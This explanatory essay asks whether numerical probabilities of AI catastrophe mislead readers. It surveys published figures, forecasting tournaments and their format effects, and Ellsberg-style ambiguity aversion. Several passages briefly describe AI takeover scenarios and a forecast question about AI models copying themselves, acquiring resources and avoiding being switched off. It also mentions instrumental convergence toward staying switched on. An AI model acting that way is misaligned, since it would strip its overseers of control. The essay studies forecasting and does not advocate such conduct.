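# Do numerical probabilities of AI catastrophe mislead by relieving discomfort with deep uncertainty?

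## What does the charge against these numbers say?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who build AI systems, or worry about them, have exchanged such figures for years. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the *New York Times* called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic" in 2023. The term reached a much wider public in the autumn of 2026.

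In early September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. The general press covered the post, including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, which noted that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Much of the reaction concerned the percentage. In the blog post *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Gold (2026) accepted that AI poses serious risks but asked people at AI companies to warn about them without made-up numbers.

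One problem with the numbers is that "doom" has no agreed meaning. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Speakers also use different time spans, and often give none. The table below lists figures that were in circulation in the second half of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton's figure comes from Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*; Hinton is a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer. The last row comes from Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, a column about the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI programs do the forecasting.

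| Who | Figure | Event | Time span, as reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade | Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | the coming decades | Constantin |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | a catastrophic outcome | none | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom" | none | Scribner |
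| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | none | Scribner |
| AI forecasting programs | under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills a billion or so people | by 2030; by 2050 | Harford |

Nobody can put these rows on one scale without adding assumptions the speakers did not supply. For example, someone might give an AI takeover a 30% chance and think that extinction would follow a takeover one time in three. That person's p(doom) is 30% if "doom" means takeover and 10% if it means extinction.

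Paul Christiano gave a warning without a numerical probability when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026. Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and called this his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own are in control, and a human who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require any deaths.

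Christiano soon put numbers on the warning anyway. He said that it was hard to say what "high" meant, then offered "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that the true risk was lower because governments might slow development. A week later Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, asked him where he would place the risk over the next six to twelve months. He answered "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed without precautions. He was choosing between two orders of magnitude and attached a condition, but the headline of Constantin's (2026) news report was *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

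So by mid-November the public had two figures near 10% from two well-placed people, but the figures had little in common. Hubinger gave a lower bound on the chance of extinction over ten years, while Christiano gave a rough estimate of the chance of takeover over one year. If the danger were the same every year, which neither is known to believe, 10% a year would compound to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over a decade, while 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year. Even careful critics lose track of time spans. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restates the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030.

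### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that guides a person's bets and other choices. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain would pay up to 25 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and would carry an umbrella if getting soaked would be more than four times as bad as the bother of carrying it. A point estimate is a single number for an unknown quantity, with no range. Most of the figures in the table are not point estimates, since Hubinger gave a lower bound and Hinton and Amodei gave ranges, but other people tend to repeat them as if they were.

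Two books published in 1921 drew the distinction behind most of the criticism. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where one can work out the odds, either by counting equally likely outcomes, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for cases that resemble nothing in the records closely enough for either method to work. Knight was writing about business, where a firm can insure against a risk and so turn it into an ordinary cost, but has to bear uncertainty itself. He thought profit was the reward for bearing it.

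In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes treats probability as a logical relation, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conclusion. He thought that not every such degree has a number, and that some pairs of probabilities cannot even be ranked. He also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. Someone who has studied a thousand similar cases and someone who has studied none can both say 10%, and the figure alone does not show the difference in their evidence.

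Economists now usually call a situation "risk" when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and "ambiguity" when they are unknown or disputed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates how the two mix with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The sides you have seen suggest a one in three chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on the unseen sides. The uncertainty comes partly from the randomness of the roll and partly from ignorance of the unseen sides, and CSET argues that ignorance is the larger part in questions of AI risk.

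Now suppose that nobody knows how many sides the object has, and that the people round the table disagree about whether it is a die. This is deep uncertainty, meaning ambiguity so severe that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of outcomes. AI catastrophe fits this description well. A person can still have a credence about it, because deep uncertainty describes the state of the evidence and expert opinion, and individuals often hold firm beliefs on thin evidence.

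### Four claims in one charge

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes the fullest case against the numbers. It calls such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and "highly misleading" as a guide to policy. Shendruk calls them "a hunch with a percent sign". Harford suggests that people turn to numbers because keeping all the strands of the question in your head is vexing, so "why not just make up a number"? These complaints contain four separate claims.

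1. The numbers are not settled credences. The people who state them do not hold them as beliefs on which they would act.
2. People want the numbers because an open question is uncomfortable.
3. The numbers change what readers believe or do.
4. Readers end up worse informed than they would be with words, ranges or silence.

Hinton has given critics their best material for doubting that speakers mean the numbers they give. In August 2026, Scribner reports, he told CNN that anybody who estimates probabilities like that "is really just making a wild guess". In October, after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called Hinton's 10% to 20% "not grounded on science", Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk. He said you would not get on a bus if you were told there was a 10% possibility it would crash. That remark treats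 10% as a reason to act, which is how a credence works, though his reply can also be read as a retreat from the number. A gut feeling can be a credence too, because the definition does not depend on where the belief came from. Gold grants that the figures are subjective credences, built mostly from prior opinion and judgement, but still objects to publishing them. Calling the figures hunches confuses a lack of evidence with a lack of belief.

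The claim about discomfort has the least support so far. Harford's line is a columnist's joke, and he goes on to list quite different reasons why people make predictions: small talk, attention, reputation, and sometimes a real wish to make better decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment within the AI safety community. Keynes gave another explanation in 1937, in an article defending his *General Theory*. He wrote that no calculable probability exists for matters such as the prospect of a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention, but that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had calculated one. On that account, people ask for a number because they have a decision to make, and discomfort with the open question has little to do with it. Psychologists study the wish for any definite answer under the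 name "need for closure", so the claim can be tested. Even if it is true, it isn't evidence against the numbers themselves. A patient who asks about survival rates because not knowing is unbearable gets the same rates from the hospital's records as a calm patient does.

Critics mostly assume that the figures influence people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a strong bias towards treating quantified risks as more valid than qualitative ones. Gold thinks that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assume it is an expert estimate. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports Huang's complaint that predictions of AI doom "are hurtful", which makes sense only if listeners respond to them. These are reasonable guesses, but none of the three is backed by a measurement. Influence is also not harmful in itself. A reader who thought the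 danger was science fiction, and who changes their mind on learning that Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%, may well be better informed. A speaker can also invent a figure on the spot that everyone ignores, in which case the number is insincere but has no effect.

Whether the numbers leave readers worse informed depends on what would replace them. Gold would prefer warnings in words. Christiano's opening sentence was such a warning, and it left each listener to decide what "high" meant. A listener who took it to mean 5% would have guessed a tenth of the 50% that Christiano had in mind for development at full speed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work Harford describes, took up numerical forecasting for much the same reason: experts who predicted in vague words were rarely held to account.

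Harford also has a story that points the other way, from Kees van der Heijden's book on scenario planning. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but had not thought seriously about what form that power would take, so they missed the laptop and the games console. Even if their forecast was accurate and they fully believed it, it took the place of the conversation the company needed. A p(doom) could do the same even to a reader who ignores it, if an article gave the percentage instead of an account of how the disaster would happen.

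So each claim can be true while the others are false. The charge that the numbers mislead *by* relieving discomfort is stronger than any of them, because it also requires that getting a figure makes readers feel the matter is settled and stop asking questions. If people crave a number and the number misleads them, but they keep asking questions as before, then the craving did not cause the harm.

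### Relief from fear and relief from not knowing

The claim that these probabilities relieve discomfort seems odd at first, because Gold also approvingly cites the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who accuses technologists like Hubinger of irresponsibly spreading fear. A number can hardly both comfort and frighten people unless discomfort with uncertainty is distinct from fear of catastrophe.

A probability of AI catastrophe can affect two kinds of discomfort, fear of the event and the strain of not knowing how likely it is. A figure of 25% can ease the strain while making the fear worse, much as bad news from a medical test can bring grim relief that the waiting is over. A very low figure could ease both. When Harford reports the AI forecasters' estimate of a less than 0.5% chance by 2030, he adds that readers may or may not find it reassuring.

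The mathematician Timothy Gowers was more comfortable without an estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), he admits that part of him had actively resisted thinking about the subject. He asks whether, if he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. Without an estimate, he had no such duty. This is one man's recollection, but it shows that people do not always want the question settled.

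The two kinds of relief should also lead to different behaviour. Someone who wants relief from fear should look for low figures and avoid or dispute high ones. Someone who only wants the question settled should be nearly as content with 25% as with 1%. That person should be most annoyed by an expert like Hinton, who in a recent BBC interview called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

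## Do the people who give these numbers believe them?

Hinton can say that nobody knows how to estimate this risk and still believe his own 10%, since a person can hold a probability based on very little evidence. His belief would show in how he treats the figure. Someone who really believes 10% gives about the same answer a week later, unless relevant news has changed it. They also give consistent answers when the question is reworded or narrowed, such as 90% for survival, one in ten when asked for odds, and no more than 10% for any one way the catastrophe could happen. And they make the choices that a one in ten chance would justify, even where those choices would be silly at one in a million.

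A number can pass all these tests and still be inexact or badly wrong. Someone whose belief is no more precise than "between 5% and 20%" passes if their answers stay within that range and their choices would be the same at either end. A number fails if the speaker made it up on the spot and would have made up a different one on another day.

### From one week to the next

People with a credence of 10% should expect it to change as they learn more, but they should not be able to predict the direction, because anyone who expects to be at 20% next month already has a reason to be at 20% today. This limits how much movement is reasonable. If the direction of each change is unpredictable, the expected square of the change equals the expected rise in the square of the credence. The credence ends at 0 or 1 when the matter is settled, so for a starting credence of p₀, the squared changes have an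 expected total of p₀ − p₀², or p₀(1 − p₀). For 10%, that is 0.09. A single swing from 10% to 30% and back adds 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which is nearly all of that total. So someone who says 10% on cheerful days and 30% on gloomy ones, month after month, is mostly reporting their mood.

The same reasoning limits big jumps. A person with a credence of 0.1% should give themselves at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%, because a larger chance would by itself push today's figure above 0.1%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He advises people who said 0.1% last year and say 10% now to admit the mistake instead of defending the old number, and he reports having said "oops" himself about various things. One reader commented under the essay that a proper Bayesian would not expect to flip between two views a few times a week, all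 year.

Some people who publish figures admit that theirs are rough. One forecaster, asked online why his p(doom) had fallen from 85% to 70%, said that he had thought hard about when powerful AI would arrive but felt much less stable about p(doom). The questioner had noticed that the drop, though it looks modest, doubles the chance of survival from 15% to 30%. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why*, a blogger concedes that his earlier figure came "mostly through vibes". He got the new one, with its two decimal places, by giving a probability to each of the standard arguments.

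However, a person's estimates can differ because they answer different questions, even when the person's views have not changed. In March 2023 Astral Codex Ten (2023), a widely read blog, listed Paul Christiano's figure as 10% to 20%. A month later Christiano published his own list in a post called *My views on doom*. He put the chance that humans build AI systems that take over at 15%, the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Someone who quoted first the 15% and then the 46% as his p(doom) could report a threefold rise when his views had not changed. His much-quoted "coin flip" of 2026 is for another event, a takeover within three years if development goes as fast as possible.

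A direct test of stability would ask the same people for their p(doom) twice, a couple of weeks apart. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has done something similar over a longer gap. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-run questions). In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panelists forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

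That is less steady than it sounds, because one level is a wide band when the group averages all lay between 7 and 8.1. The other quarter moved by more than one level, which is the distance from credit cards to electricity. Over the same nine months of news, 15% of people moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that. Some of them may have had good reasons, but much of this is probably noise.

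### What four months of argument changed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a serious attempt to get people to give considered forecasts. FRI ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's written case before giving their last answers. For the extinction questions, humanity counted as extinct if fewer than about 5,000 people were left.

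FRI's research director told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses on the short-run questions, to be paid in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes to people whose explanations their teammates found most useful. Nobody can pay a bonus in 2100 on a question about extinction, so FRI asked for each person's own belief without a reward, then rewarded them for closely predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. In a separate experiment on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public, this indirect reward worked about as well as paying for accuracy, and both did better than no reward. The tournament's headline extinction figures come from the unrewarded answers.

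At the start of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger does not rely on even this much convergence, because the forecasts were not independent and news during the tournament could explain the experts' drop. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the original report, summarizes the results as large-scale disagreement and minimal convergence.

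Individual estimates varied enormously around the medians. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of experts and superforecasters together gave estimates from about one in a million to 37%. The highest superforecaster estimate was some 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their estimates for extinction by 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude, which would be unlikely if all of them had a worked-out view.

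Argument had so little effect partly because of the format. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants describe waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and reading notes that others had written in a hurry. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. An expert who borrows a number from Ord may well believe it, but if they hold it out of deference, a stranger's criticism of the arguments will not change it much.

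Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the stalemate. They suggest that participants were looking for confirmation of their views when any embarrassing miss was far off, since people who weighed the evidence as probability theory requires should have moved towards each other. They support this with the finding that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. FRI also found that people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This may reflect a general gloominess that would raise their figures for any risk, or a considered belief that the world is fragile. Karger says the data don't show which.

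In the spring of 2023, FRI tried again with a better format. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them spend perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group typically put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger thinks each side came to understand the other's arguments, but their estimates hardly moved. They also named short-run events that would change their minds. Even the best of these would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

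The sceptics' answers are nevertheless consistent with each other in a way that invented numbers usually aren't. They gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They said such a finding would raise their figure for catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, so they had also stated in advance how much a specific piece of news would matter to them. This pathway contributes 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which fits within their total of 0.1%. The two sides gave much closer figures for a broader set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years, 40% from the worried group and 30% from the sceptics. Most of their disagreement was about timing, but a p(doom) "by 2100" makes it look like a disagreement about whether catastrophe will happen at all.

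### Did the figures follow the evidence?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field did about equally well on these, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

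The correlations between accuracy on these checkable questions and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. People who did well on the questions were about as worried about extinction as people who did badly, so we can't use accuracy on them to decide whose estimates to trust. This result is little evidence about sincerity, since people can sincerely believe inaccurate forecasts.

The errors about AI are more useful here, because people who believe their probabilities should revise them in response. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Someone who thinks fast progress makes catastrophe likelier,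 and who learns that progress is faster than they thought, should raise their probability of catastrophe.

LEAP's experts think that faster AI progress makes catastrophe more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI capabilities progress slowly, and at 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. By the panel's estimates, then, a person who moves from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress should multiply their risk estimate by about five.

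On the ten-level scale of AI's impact, the panel's forecasts did move in the right direction between 2025 and 2026. The average expert forecast rose by 0.20 of a level and the average superforecaster forecast by 0.39, while the public's hardly changed. Superforecasters had been further off about AI in the earlier tournament, so it fits that they made the bigger correction. But the question was about impact, and someone can expect more impact without expecting more danger. Settling this would require comparing the tournament participants' original extinction forecasts with the ones they would give now, having seen how far off they were.

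### Percentages and odds

A real credence should also stay the same when the units change, since 0.1% and one in a thousand are the same number. To test this on the public, FRI asked several hundred people recruited through the website Prolific the tournament's questions in the usual percentage format. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first thought the institute could have asked random people on the internet instead of running the tournament.

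FRI then asked the same people for odds and showed them eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median estimate for extinction from any cause dropped to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI dropped from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. No one could honestly express a single belief about the risk as both of those AI figures.

The result does not show that the lower number is correct. FRI changed both the format and the list of examples, and the examples influenced the answers. When the institute removed the lowest entries from the list in follow-up work, several people chose the lowest of those that remained. They may have meant only that the event was as unlikely as anything on the list. Percentages push answers upwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a long line of research in which people overestimate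 rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1. Nobody can answer below zero, so when the true probability is tiny, almost any error is an overestimate.

Comparison with a known risk can also help people estimate probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American will ever die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the correct answer of around one in 50,000. This is only one guess, so it is weak evidence.

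An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, thought that experts' answers would vary less with the format than the public's, because most of the experts had already formed views on these questions and superforecasters are used to probabilities in any format. That is plausible, and the commenter who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that we still don't know how much less. The public's estimates fell by six orders of magnitude, so superforecasters' could fall by three and AI experts' by four and still count as less affected. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become about 1 in 260,000 and the AI experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, which would nearly eliminate the well-known disagreement between the two groups.

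In 2024 Karger said that FRI had not yet tried the odds format on either group. He did have early results from a few hundred people, which showed that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers about rare events whose true frequency is known. In September 2025 the institute listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among the work it had "coming soon". *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris 2023) describes the institute's earlier plan to test whether top forecasters with good incentives can tell 0.001% from 0.000001% without contradicting themselves. If they can't, any extinction figure far below 1% means only "very small".

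Rewording the question while still asking for a percentage changes the answers less. In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, giving each respondent only one of three versions of the extinction question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% for the version about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, and 5% for the version about AI advances in the next 100 years.

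These answers are inconsistent. Every catastrophe that comes from losing control of advanced AI also comes from AI advances, so the narrower event cannot be twice as likely as the broader one. The 2022 survey had the same reversal. Mentioning lost control probably made the catastrophe easier to picture, and so made it seem likelier. Still, the answers differ only by a factor of two, and because people answer in round numbers, a modest shift in responses is enough to move a median from 5% to 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so most of them would probably have been on the same side of 10% whichever version they saw. However, AI Impacts never asked for odds, so its respondents never faced the test that the public failed.

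Even the people who collect these numbers can misreport what was asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first LEAP report, presented one result as the panel's probability for an outcome when panelists had in fact forecast how other panelists would answer. Readers pointed this out under the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the post and the report. A forecast of other people's answers can be sincere and well calibrated without being the forecaster's own belief about AI.

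### Acting on the number

Bets are the standard way to find out what somebody believes, but they work badly here because no one can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. The usual workaround is for the sceptic to pay now and for the worried person to repay more later if everyone is still alive. Suppose the repayment is due in 14 years and both sides could earn 4% a year elsewhere. With no risk of doom, £100 now is worth £173 then. In return for £100 now, someone whose p(doom) for the period is 1% should agree to repay up to £175. That limit rises to £182 at 5% and £216 at 20%. A small difference in the interest rate would affect the limit more than the difference between a p(doom) of 1% and one of 5%. Such a bet could expose someone who says 50% and doesn't mean it, but it would reveal little else.

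People do sometimes ask for bets. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders polled 59 attendees. In the comments under the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, someone asked Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whether any bet against the early arrival of transformative AI would suit both sides. Shlegeris had just put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He broadly agreed with Greenblatt's guess that extinction would follow a takeover about a quarter of the time, within 300 years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction by that route. Shlegeris did more than pick an alarming number, because he considered the chance of takeover and the chance of extinction after it separately.

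Careers are better evidence of belief than bets, but they are imprecise. The people in that survey, most of whom have chosen to work on the problem, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Someone who put the risk at one in 30 million would have little reason to do that work. But a career choice only shows whether someone's estimate is above or below some threshold. Anyone who would leave a good job over a 5% chance of catastrophe would also leave it over 25%, so the choice doesn't show which number they believe. Superforecasters' choices can reveal their beliefs too. Three declined Karger's invitation because they thought the experts were simply wrong, and said they would rather do crosswords.

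It is harder to tell whether the head of an AI company believes his number. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25% and runs a company that builds the technology. This is consistent if he thinks rivals would build it anyway and less carefully, but someone who privately thought the risk was 0.1% would run the same company. His calls for slowing down are better evidence, since they could hurt his company, but he could just as easily make them if he believed the risk was 5% rather than 25%.

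### Who has a credence, and how fine is it?

The people most likely to believe their numbers are those who work on AI risk and the forecasters who stayed through long argument about it. Many of them can break the figure into parts and say what would change it, and have arranged their working lives accordingly. Their numbers are still coarse. Answers in the summit survey ran from 5% to 95%, partly because people read "permanent human disempowerment" differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment that might not even be bad. Another did not count a future in which AI ran things but human preferences still had a major influence. Once it is clear which event someone means, their 25% is probably precise to within a factor of two or so. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Hinton's 10% to 20% are about as exact as such beliefs get.

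Sceptical superforecasters very likely believe that extinction from AI this century is improbable, and they kept that view through months of pressure. We can be less sure that they believe their specific figure of 0.38%. Until someone has tried the odds format on them, the safe reading is that they put the probability well under 5%, and it could be several orders of magnitude lower.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were unfamiliar with most of the core ideas of AI safety. Only 21% of the 111 surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. A researcher can believe a probability without knowing the term. But a 5% from someone who has never thought about how the catastrophe would happen is closer to a refusal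 to say zero than a real estimate, and a survey median mixes these answers with considered ones.

Most members of the public have no probability of AI extinction in mind. They have an attitude, something like "unlikely, I hope", and the answer format turns it into 2% or 1 in 30 million. Even people who know public policy well turn attitudes into numbers this way. Karger recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then putting the chance of extinction at around 15%.

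None of this means forecasters should always round. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) examined 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events and found that rounding them lost information. Barbara Mellers, a co-author, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, which follows this work for its own forecasts of mass killing, that words and coarse scales made forecasts less accurate and that the best forecasters lost the most. Jeffrey Friedman noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But those forecasters answered questions that closed within months or a year or so, and they got a score each time, which is how a person learns that their 3% and their 8% are different. Nobody has had that feedback on a P(doom) estimate.

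## Why do people prefer known odds to unknown ones?

Interviewers keep asking for a probability of AI catastrophe, though nobody can check whether 10% is a better figure than 3%. One possible reason is that people prefer known odds to unknown ones, and a percentage sounds like known odds. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion and have studied it since 1961, when the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published a puzzle about coloured balls.

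### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg asks the reader to imagine an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You will draw one ball at random. You first choose between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | You win $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | exactly 1/3 |
| II | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
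| III | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

The people Ellsberg asked very often chose I over II and IV over III. Each choice looks sensible by itself because the chosen bet has a known chance of winning, but no single probability of drawing black is consistent with both choices.

If black has probability b, yellow must have probability 2/3 − b, because red has probability 1/3. Someone who bets on the likelier win and prefers I to II must think that b is less than 1/3. Bet III wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is 1 − b, and bet IV wins with probability 2/3. If the same person prefers IV to III, they must think that 2/3 is greater than 1 − b, which means that b is greater than 1/3. No value of b fits both preferences. A bigger prize doesn't remove the contradiction, because it scales both sides of each comparison equally.

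In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if they had a probability for every event. The usual choices break his second axiom, the sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, that amount should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. Apart from yellow, III is the same bet as I, and IV is the same as II, so a person who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

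Ellsberg collected these answers informally, not in a controlled experiment, but some of the people he asked knew the axioms well. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu obeyed them, while Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg last tried him. Many people kept to their choices after thinking the conflict through, so the pattern isn't just a careless mistake. Many also still preferred red after Ellsberg took one red ball out of the urn, even though this made the known chance slightly worse than their best guess for each of the other colours.

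Imagined evidence about an urn weakened people's preference for known odds. Ellsberg described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with an unknown mixture. When he asked people to suppose they had drawn two or four balls from the second urn, half of them red, they became somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, although their best guess at the chance of drawing red was still 50%.

### Two models of the preference

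The simplest model that fits these choices is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989. A person considers every probability they find admissible, values each bet at its lowest expected utility under any of them, and takes the bet with the highest such value. If every mixture of black and yellow is admissible, and the person values money in proportion to its amount, bet I is worth $33, bet II nothing, bet III $33 and bet IV $67. The person therefore picks I over II and IV over III, as most people do.

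With so wide a range, though, the rule is too cautious to describe real people. It would make someone prefer red to black even if the urn held a single red ball beside the 60 others. Ellsberg found that people switch to the unknown odds once the known odds get bad enough. His own rule therefore takes a weighted average of a bet's value on the person's best guess and its value in the worst case, and the best guess gets more weight when the person is more confident in it. If the best guess is equal numbers of black and yellow and gets a weight of one quarter, bet II is worth about $8. If drawing some balls raises that weight to three quarters, bet II is worth $25, still less than the $33 it would be worth on the best guess alone.

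Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a different model, the smooth model, in 2005. In it, a person gives a probability to each possible mixture and works out the chance of winning under each one. The person then transforms each chance with a curve that flattens as it rises, and averages the results using those probabilities. Because the curve flattens, a drop in the chance of winning counts for more than an equal rise.

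Suppose the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and the curve is the square root. Bet I wins one time in three either way, so it scores √(1/3), or 0.58. Bet II wins either two times in three or never, so it scores the average of 0.82 and 0, or 0.41. Bet III scores 0.79 and bet IV scores 0.82, so the person again picks I and IV. Squaring bet II's score converts it back to a 17% chance, so this person would accept a known 17% chance of the prize in place of a bet on black, even though they think black is 33% likely.

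People in the smooth model thus have a definite credence but are still reluctant to bet on it. Ellsberg similarly described his cautious person as someone who doesn't expect the worst but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than their best guess. On this view, ambiguity aversion reflects how far people are willing to rely on their probability estimate, so we can't use it to determine whether they have one.

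### When the preference fades or reverses

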